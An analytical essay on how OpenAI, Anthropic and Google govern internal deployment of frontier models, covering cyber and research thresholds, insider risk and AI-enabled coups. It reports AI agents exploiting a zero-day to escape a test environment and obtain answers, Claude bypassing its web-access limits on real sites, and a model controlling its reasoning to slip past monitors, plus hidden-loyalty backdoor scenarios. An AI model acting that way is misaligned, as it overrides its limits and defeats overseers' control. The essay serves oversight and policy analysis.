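*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of the company, welcomes the attention to internal deployment but objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be of any of these claims. It also argues that behavioural tests can't give strong evidence about a scheming model, which might misbehave too rarely for testers to see. This argument is strong against the claims about values and instructions but weaker against those about monitoring and permissions, because testers can build a deliberately hostile agent and count how often it gets through.

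### Escaping oversight and outrunning it

OpenAI gives its reason beside the High cyber threshold. It says a model "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" if it could both get past its technical restrictions and act for long stretches without direction. These restrictions include monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that keep a program away from the rest of a network.

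Suppose the coding agent works in a sandbox while a monitor reads a log of its actions. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox software, gets onto the company's network and edits the log. OpenAI can no longer be sure that the agent hasn't copied its own weights, changed its score on a biology test or given itself new permissions. Each of these dangers has its own safeguard, but they all run on computers the agent can now break into.

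Hacking ability might let a model escape oversight. The argument about automated research is mostly that research might move too fast to oversee, even if the model obeys every restriction. Better sandboxes and monitors help prevent escape, but they do little about the pace of research, which calls for faster evaluation or slower development.

OpenAI accepts the argument about speed only at the Critical threshold, where it warns that a major acceleration could produce new risks faster than its current oversight could identify them. It treats High as an early sign that acceleration may be starting, and as a deadline for making progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

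That is reasonable while the model works like an assistant and a researcher checks its output, but less so once the model has permission to change training data or safety tests. Such a model could sabotage its successor without hacking anything, because OpenAI has already given it access. If it were excellent at research but mediocre at hacking, the High threshold for self-improvement would not require any safeguard against such sabotage, though the critic tentatively wished that it did.

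OpenAI might also require a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model had long-range autonomy, one of the company's research categories, and was High or Critical in any of the three main categories, which cover biology, AI research and hacking. OpenAI describes this requirement only as a "potential response".

### An early dispute over the wording

The cyber duty first mattered in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity, a first for its models, because it passed all three relevant tests and the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

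OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But the monitor reviewed actions only after the agent had taken them, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It said no such report was necessary because the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and the duty should apply only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

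The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, so a breach would also violate state law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

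The framework gives OpenAI's position some support because its explanation of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the duty itself has no such condition. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one of the five claims that OpenAI can use to meet the duty. The natural reading is that OpenAI should have written a report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously for long, instead of treating this as a reason not to write one.

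A report would have had to include evidence, and the evidence was limited. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes a flat denial of autonomy harder to accept, though it doesn't prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense, which requires a model to carry out a serious attack without direction.

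### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the agents had reached the internet through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

This closely resembled the danger OpenAI had described in 2025, because models good at hacking had got past the restrictions meant to contain them. Nobody outside the company had asked them to, so safeguards against malicious customers were irrelevant.

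*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several critics who thought the incident showed that OpenAI had already reached its Critical cyber threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The Midas Project's founder thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the rating.

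The founder also returned to the February dispute, arguing that the models had worked independently over a weekend, so OpenAI could hardly claim they lacked long-range autonomy. The founder then asked where the safeguards against misalignment were.

OpenAI gave a partial answer in August. It had been monitoring internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every run in which a model could use tools. The incident happened during a test, which doesn't obviously count as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI later concluded from further testing that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than outside it because OpenAI was testing them without those safeguards.

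### Astra

OpenAI was also preparing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, with staff on call to interrupt risky activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

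On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller experiments to check the safeguards. Some work with Astra had resumed in secure environments, but a significant amount had not. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into those environments first.

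The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For a company short of computing power, that leaves less for both research and products.

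Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company was stopping development altogether.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally rated Astra as Critical in its *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

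### Could Astra really escape?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for the Critical rating. The company gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, while experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

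Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. The rating is therefore open to dispute, though OpenAI's own results make it at least a sensible precaution.

Another test bears more directly on the reason for the internal duty. OpenAI gave Astra 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its internal systems, including programs that run untrusted code and control access to the internet. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers of protection behind such software, so this doesn't mean Astra could escape its sandbox. But the number of layers that would hold is shrinking quickly from one model to the next.

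Risk also depends on how inclined a model is to misuse its abilities, and Astra seems much less inclined to do so than Sol. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in about 55% of attempts, and Astra never did. In a simulation of staff's coding work, Astra got about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour.

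OpenAI warns that such results don't establish how Astra would behave in every setting. It also found, less reassuringly, that Astra is far better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's systems without getting caught, it sometimes avoided triggering the level of alert that pages the security team. A more sensitive monitor that could see everything Astra did caught nearly all the attempts.

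Hiding reasoning from a monitor complicates the case for a cyber threshold, because it is a way of escaping oversight that doesn't involve hacking. A model could become good at it without finding any software flaws. The ability to undermine safeguards is another of OpenAI's research categories, so it has no threshold of its own.

### A selective pause instead of a halt

OpenAI's rule for a Critical cyber model is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August it took a narrower step, stopping the work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements and continuing the rest.

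OpenAI could defend this by pointing to the framework's wording. It didn't rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had safeguards it considered sufficient. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that the company *forecasts* will reach Critical. And in February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that rating out. If it had been equally cautious with Astra, it would have treated the model as Critical from 7 August and stopped all development until the new standard was ready.

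A selective pause may still have been the better policy. The danger came from running Astra in places it could break out of, and a complete halt would also have stopped the tests that showed which safeguards worked. But the framework doesn't provide for a selective pause. OpenAI was still defining the Critical standard while applying it, and the people deciding when the work was safe enough to resume were under pressure to release the model.

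In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it again promised a revision, but it had apparently not published one by early December. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The policy therefore still seems to lack the condition about long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said in February it would make explicit in future versions.

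The threshold also doesn't explain everything that happened that summer. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face incident, and it would presumably have tightened its test environments after such an embarrassment whatever its policy required. The rating more clearly explains why OpenAI paused non-compliant work with Astra and monitored every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests.

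OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a new Astra model must pass before staff can use it. Use is then restricted for a period before the model becomes widely available as a coding agent. The company cites both Astra's cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously as reasons for its internal safeguards. These measures are the closest OpenAI has come to Google's rule that reviewers must approve a high-risk internal deployment before it begins.

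### Below High for research

OpenAI judged that neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor Astra reached even the High threshold for self-improvement. Its tests of Astra included 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved about 78% of them, which OpenAI considers a meaningful improvement on Sol but below the score that would indicate High. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra can design and run training at the largest scale.

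The self-improvement ratings therefore triggered no duties for these two models. A High rating would have made little difference. It requires only security controls at the High standard, which both models already needed because OpenAI treated them as at least High in biology and cybersecurity. For a model like Astra, the research threshold has no practical effect on internal use until the model reaches Critical in self-improvement, when OpenAI would have to halt development.

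Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were relying on models more and more. Coding models' share of research computing rose a hundredfold, and this did not require any model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement.

A cyber threshold triggered the first known Critical-level limits on OpenAI's internal use of a model, Astra. OpenAI rated Astra below High for research ability, so its ratings would not have required any of those limits if the company had attached its internal duties only to that ability.

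## How can anyone tell that the research threshold has been crossed?

A developer can usually tell that AI is speeding up its research, but most research thresholds depend on how much, which is much harder to measure. OpenAI tested directly whether Astra could hack a browser, and had an answer in less than two days. No comparable test shows whether a whole company is improving its models twice as fast as it would without AI.

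### What counts as crossing it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ask whether models could replace the company's researchers and whether AI progress has sped up. Google sets a separate threshold for each question. Anthropic, and OpenAI at its Critical level, consider the threshold crossed if the answer to either question is yes.

| Company | Replacement test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Models can do the work of any team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Models have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
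| OpenAI | An AI agent does research better than human scientists | A generation's worth of improvement takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this lasts for several months |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Progress is twice as fast as normal, plausibly in large part because of automation |

A model that could do all the research for four times what the staff cost would pass Anthropic's replacement test but not Google's. The companies' speed tests differ more than their replacement tests. Google's test uses the word "substantially", but Google gives no number for it. A company whose rate of progress tripled would be well past Anthropic's threshold and probably still short of OpenAI's, though Anthropic and OpenAI measure from different starting points.

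Anthropic defines "normal" progress the most carefully. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This prevents a company from meeting the threshold just because it had a slow year beforehand. The cause of the speedup also matters, since more staff or chips could double the pace too. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

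### Why double means 81 times

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit of it. The effective scale of training then grows 9 times:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the result is 81 times, not 18:

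9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold in the year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. So without faster growth in computing power, doubling overall progress requires tripling algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, a full year would multiply effective scale by 9 five times over, or by about 59,000.

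Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing from doubling progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster researchers don't get more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the consequences with a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of each. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.)

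With twice the labour and the same computing power, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms would then bring a 4.7-fold gain in a year instead of a 3-fold one, and effective scale would grow about 14 times instead of 9, which is only about 1.2 normal years of progress. To double total progress, the company would have to triple algorithmic progress, which would take nine times the labour.

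Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company normally makes up for this by hiring, but it can't hire fast enough to sustain a doubled pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace.

The equal weighting is an assumption. If λ is 1.40, the uncertain historical estimate used earlier, a little over twice the labour would triple algorithmic progress. Until someone establishes how much labour matters, even a perfect measurement of researchers' productivity would leave the pace of progress very uncertain.

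### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from task evaluations, which give a model pieces of research work and score the results. Developers can run them as soon as a model exists, but the evaluations become less useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task evaluations had saturated by August 2026, meaning that strong models all scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

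Saturation had already weakened the company's previous Risk Report, from February, so the company had to rely on other evidence to claim that the risk was very low. METR's outside evaluation, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

Tests that haven't saturated can disagree with one another. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 62.8%. But on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a wide range of other skills. That is plausible,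 and if so, a general index can miss the models that matter most for this threshold.

Staff surveys cover the whole job, including parts that no test captures. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and calibration of the survey evidence in the February report. The average is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but both numbers are rough, so the agreement could be chance.

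People are also poor judges of why their work has sped up. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that it tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Output measures don't rely on opinion. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. This is good evidence that the work changed, but not good evidence of how much research has sped up.

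Thomas Kwa of METR has reasoned from a simple limit on the gains from faster coding, though not all his colleagues accept his assumptions. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could finish at most twice as many projects. A 45-fold rise in code per engineer is far beyond that limit. Either AI has also sped up the other half of the work, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. An engineer might now write ten versions of an experiment instead of one, and learn little more from them.

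Capability trends come closest to what the speed tests measure. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

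Even that wide interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they cover only well-specified tasks.

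The baseline is also a problem. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The company's policy requires a comparison with its fastest extended period, so METR's ratio of 1.9 could be lower if calculated as the policy requires.

METR based its overall estimate of a doubling on more than the index, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

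### The company as its own test subject

Google may use information about its own progress, alongside evaluations, to judge whether it is near a research threshold, because it expects nobody to try much harder at AI research than it does. Its employees are already trying to get as much research out of its models as they can, so if they have used a model heavily for months and research has not sped up, that is evidence that the model falls short of the acceleration threshold.

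The same reasoning doesn't work for biological misuse. Google's employees aren't trying to build a pathogen, so Google can't learn from their use of the model what a determined group could do with it. Google has to estimate that from tests, because it can't wait for someone to use the model in an attack.

A developer that judges a new model by its effect on the company's own research progress may underestimate the model at first, because staff may need months to learn to use it well. Outsiders also can't check this measure the way they can run a biology test on a released model, because they can't rerun a year of the company's research to see how it would have gone without AI.

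### Why the trend shows up late

Analysts can score a model on an index only once the model exists, and by then the research behind it is finished. One high score could also be a fluke, so they need scores from several models before they can say that the trend has changed.

Suppose a company's research doubles in pace on 1 January, and the company finishes a new model every three months. The first model to benefit arrives in April. It scores well, but some earlier models also scored well and turned out to be exceptions. The July model makes a new trend look likely, and the October model makes it hard to deny. By then the company has made eighteen months of normal progress in nine months.

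Outsiders see the change even later, because the newest models are in use only inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. Adding internal models makes that explanation much harder to believe and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees got access to it, working from records and interviews without trying the models itself.

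According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged the delay in its prospectus, describing much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". Some evidence arrives sooner, such as measurements taken during training, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for the next model. METR had called for more of these leading indicators in its May review. But someone still has to use them to predict capability, and they are also what a company least wants its competitors to see.

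### 1.97 or "less than 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The report covered models up to 15 July. METR read the private version and published its own assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November.

Anthropic had been less sure in private. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

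METR was right about this. In Anthropic's example, a year at 1.97 times the normal pace would multiply effective scale by 76 instead of 81, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. The published wording was accurate, but it suggested a comfortable margin below the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Cotra had read METR's broader study of Anthropic, published the same day as the review, and thought the company had crossed the threshold.

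METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on that study and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information that supported them. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. This is a serious gap, because the threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size.

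Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up. The concern is legitimate, since a convincing account of why the pace of research doubled would probably help a competitor do the same. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

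Readers therefore have a well-informed outsider's judgement, which is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but they still can't work out for themselves whether the factor is 1.5 or 2.5.

### When a duty waits for the finding

If a duty begins when the developer finds that it has met the threshold, all this uncertainty affects whether the duty applies. With estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, two developers could look at the same data and disagree in good faith about whether they are above a threshold of 2, and the one that says it is below would avoid the duty.

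The delay can also be long. Anthropic announced its determination on 10 November. If its models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months passed before the announcement, equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the normal pace. Safeguards introduced only after the determination would not have covered any of the work that models did on their successors in that time.

A developer can also change the threshold's definition as its models approach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated research threshold among the policy changes since February. Mowshowitz finds the new wording more specific but harder to parse. He expects any leading company to modify or find a way to ignore a threshold if its models cross it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their definitions don't cover. If he is right, the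 company's judgement at the time decides what happens, which a threshold fixed in advance was supposed to prevent.

Anthropic can meet the threshold by *expecting* a doubling, which addresses part of the delay. It also acknowledges in its policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards.

Another option is to start the duty when a developer can no longer show that it is below the threshold. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. For research, such a rule would produce many false alarms, because a developer whose best estimate was 1.5 might still be unable to rule out 2. That might be acceptable if the duty were to log what agents do and review their changes to training code, since a false alarm would then impose a relatively small burden. It would be much harder to justify halting development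 on the same evidence.

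## Which internal risks does the research threshold miss?

Even if a company could measure it perfectly, a research threshold would cover only the dangers that grow with research ability. An employee can misuse a model that is mediocre at research, a company's leaders can use one for their own ends, and an agent can do damage through bad judgement long before it could replace a researcher. In some of these cases the developer has had no working safeguard. More often it has had one, but no published threshold required it, so outsiders couldn't tell when it should be in place or whether the company might drop it.

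### Employees and contractors

In its framework, Google concludes that "baseline controls" such as background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to manage insider misuse at its biological, cyber and manipulation levels. It still monitors for future insider risks.

Much of this is sensible. A company knows who its employees are, can see what they do on its computers, and can dismiss them or report them to the police. A terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen would also find it far easier to open a customer account than to get hired as an engineer at Google.

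But background checks and access restrictions leave a gap. A background check covers a person's past, so it can't identify someone who becomes radicalised or starts working for a foreign government after joining. Access restrictions keep most staff away from the model's weights, but they do little to stop an employee who is allowed to use the model from asking it for something dangerous.

That employee may also have access to a more dangerous model than any customer does, such as the version Kwon and Casper describe, which complies with any request. Suppose one of the two hundred engineers with the coding agent wants help with a pathogen. A customer would have to get the request past a filter and the model's training to refuse, and would risk a ban with each attempt. The engineer may be able to ask a version with neither protection, among dozens of ordinary requests that day. If nobody reviews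 what staff ask, very little would prevent the engineer from getting help.

Insiders can also be a very large group. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the results in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that about 50,000 contractors had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This went on for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and none of the traffic reached the company's review systems. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic prepares for.

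Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message that people had sent. Staff then read the 62 high-risk conversations that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served harmful purposes as well as harmless ones. In a separate case, a few contractors gained unauthorized access to models and used them outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters.

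If one person in 100,000 were a would-be attacker, as in the earlier hypothetical comparison of customers with staff, 50,000 contractors would include 0.5 would-be attackers on average, ten times as many as 5,000 employees.

None of this happened at Google, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But Anthropic had overlooked these contractors in its February Risk Report, and now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. Google's confidence in its baseline controls depends on knowing who has access to which version of a model and whether the controls are running. Google presents no evidence of either in its framework, so outsiders can't check its conclusion, though it may well be right.

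### Why should protection against insiders wait?

Anthropic went further than Google in 2025 by excluding some insiders from its security standard. It had designed ASL-3 security to stop most attackers, including its own employees, from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, limited the standard's coverage of insiders to "basic" risk, meaning people with no access to the systems that process the weights. The policy classed anyone who had lasting access to those systems, or could request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider and excluded them. According to Anthropic's page on the policy's history, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

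These definitions classify insiders by access rather than skill, so an average engineer who can request an hour on the right machines counts as sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in the sales department counts as basic. Among insiders, the standard covered only the basic ones, which left out the employees with the most opportunity to steal the weights. Anthropic made the change in the month it first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards.

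Anthropic may still have had checks on these people after excluding them from the standard. In October 2024, it described plans to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, grant that access only temporarily, have testers simulate insider attacks, and encourage staff to report suspicious colleagues through a dedicated programme. Several of these measures apply directly to the group it later excluded. But Anthropic had called the plans non-binding, and after May 2025 it no longer had to show that they would work against an engineer with legitimate access.

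Anthropic currently recommends guarding against malicious employees, including the chief executive, only at the research threshold. Some of the reasons for waiting are good. An insider who controls thousands of automated researchers could do far more harm than one with a chatbot that has some knowledge of biology. It is also hard to stop a chief executive from bypassing a rule, because someone must be able to grant permissions, and that person usually works for the chief executive.

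Anthropic justified the 2025 exclusion by saying that its biological threat models involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That is plausible for its lower biological threshold, which concerns many people with an ordinary science degree becoming able to make a weapon. It is much less plausible for the higher threshold, which Anthropic defines as the point where a model could replace one of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. That team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. It would need the cooperation of only one employee with access to the model, and could afford to pay that person.

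At this biological threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against people who use a developer's products or steal its weights. An employee who secretly asks an internal model the team's questions does neither. The recommendation on employees would apply only if that model, or another at the company, had also reached the research threshold. It's hard to see why the ability to automate AI research should determine whether the developer guards against that employee.

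The case for waiting is reasonable for the most demanding measures but weak for the simple ones. In 2023 Anthropic promised to log and monitor its own staff's use of any ASL-3 model, regardless of which ability made the model dangerous, so it evidently thought this was practical for a company to do before its research was automated.

### Leaders who want the model for themselves

Vetting and monitoring employees doesn't help much if the danger comes from the people who run the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. In the past, anyone who attempted this needed many soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and specialists to operate the weapons, and those people could refuse. Once AI systems can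 do the same jobs, a leader has fewer people to persuade.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the strongest models, and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

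The second and third could begin with internal deployment. For example, a chief executive persuades two trusted engineers to add a hidden loyalty to a model during training. The model passes its safety tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in circumstances that the testers never create. Staff then use the model to help train its successors, which inherit the loyalty, and several generations later an army buys one of them to control its drones. The army's own tests might not reveal the loyalty either.

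A company can misuse its exclusive access to a model without tampering with it. It could use an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign against a bill that would regulate the company, or offer one government a military advantage that no other country could buy. Both fall short of a coup and might be legal, so it is difficult to write a rule against these early steps.

Anthropic's research threshold applies in principle to any field where very fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. The company's examples are AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. Its current evaluations for this threshold are therefore not designed to detect a model that could transform weapons design but does little for AI research.

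Developers can reply that models will probably be able to automate AI research before they can run an army or a government, which is harder than most of the work in an AI laboratory. If so, a research threshold would come into force before exclusive access was enough to seize a country. This argument is fairly convincing, although the warning could be short if automated research then accelerated. It's much less convincing for hidden loyalties, because someone could plant one in a model well below the threshold and rely on later models to inherit it.

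They could also point to competition. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, each has few capabilities that the others lack. This offers real protection today, but it would offer less if one company's research sped up enough for a lead of a few months to become decisive.

The remedies also have drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with multiple stakeholders. Sharing a model makes it easier to steal, but strict security keeps it in fewer hands, which helps someone planning to abuse it. Giving access to a handful of independent institutions might be a tolerable compromise. A public release would do more to break the monopoly, but it would also give the model to every other kind of attacker.

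Another weakness of a capability threshold against this threat is that the people who might abuse the model also decide whether it has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A leader with bad intentions would have a strong reason to find that the model fell just short, and uncertain measurements would make that finding hard to disprove. Employees might object, but Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders will come to need fewer employees.

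Anthropic has begun to assess part of this risk. Its 2025 pilot sabotage assessment excluded threats that centered on people's intent to do harm, so it would not have covered a model that followed an executive's secret orders. In August 2026, Anthropic included deliberately engineered misalignment and rated the risk from it as low. Mowshowitz notes that this rating alone would prevent the company from calling the overall risk "very low", since the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

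On balance, the critics are right that waiting until AI automates research is too late to address hidden loyalties. The research threshold is about right for exclusive access, but a leader who wants that access shouldn't be the one to judge whether the company has reached the threshold.

### Careless agents below the threshold

An agent can also cause harm inside a company even if nobody intends it and the agent isn't especially good at research. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. It ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data, and bypassed limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and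 notified each agency.

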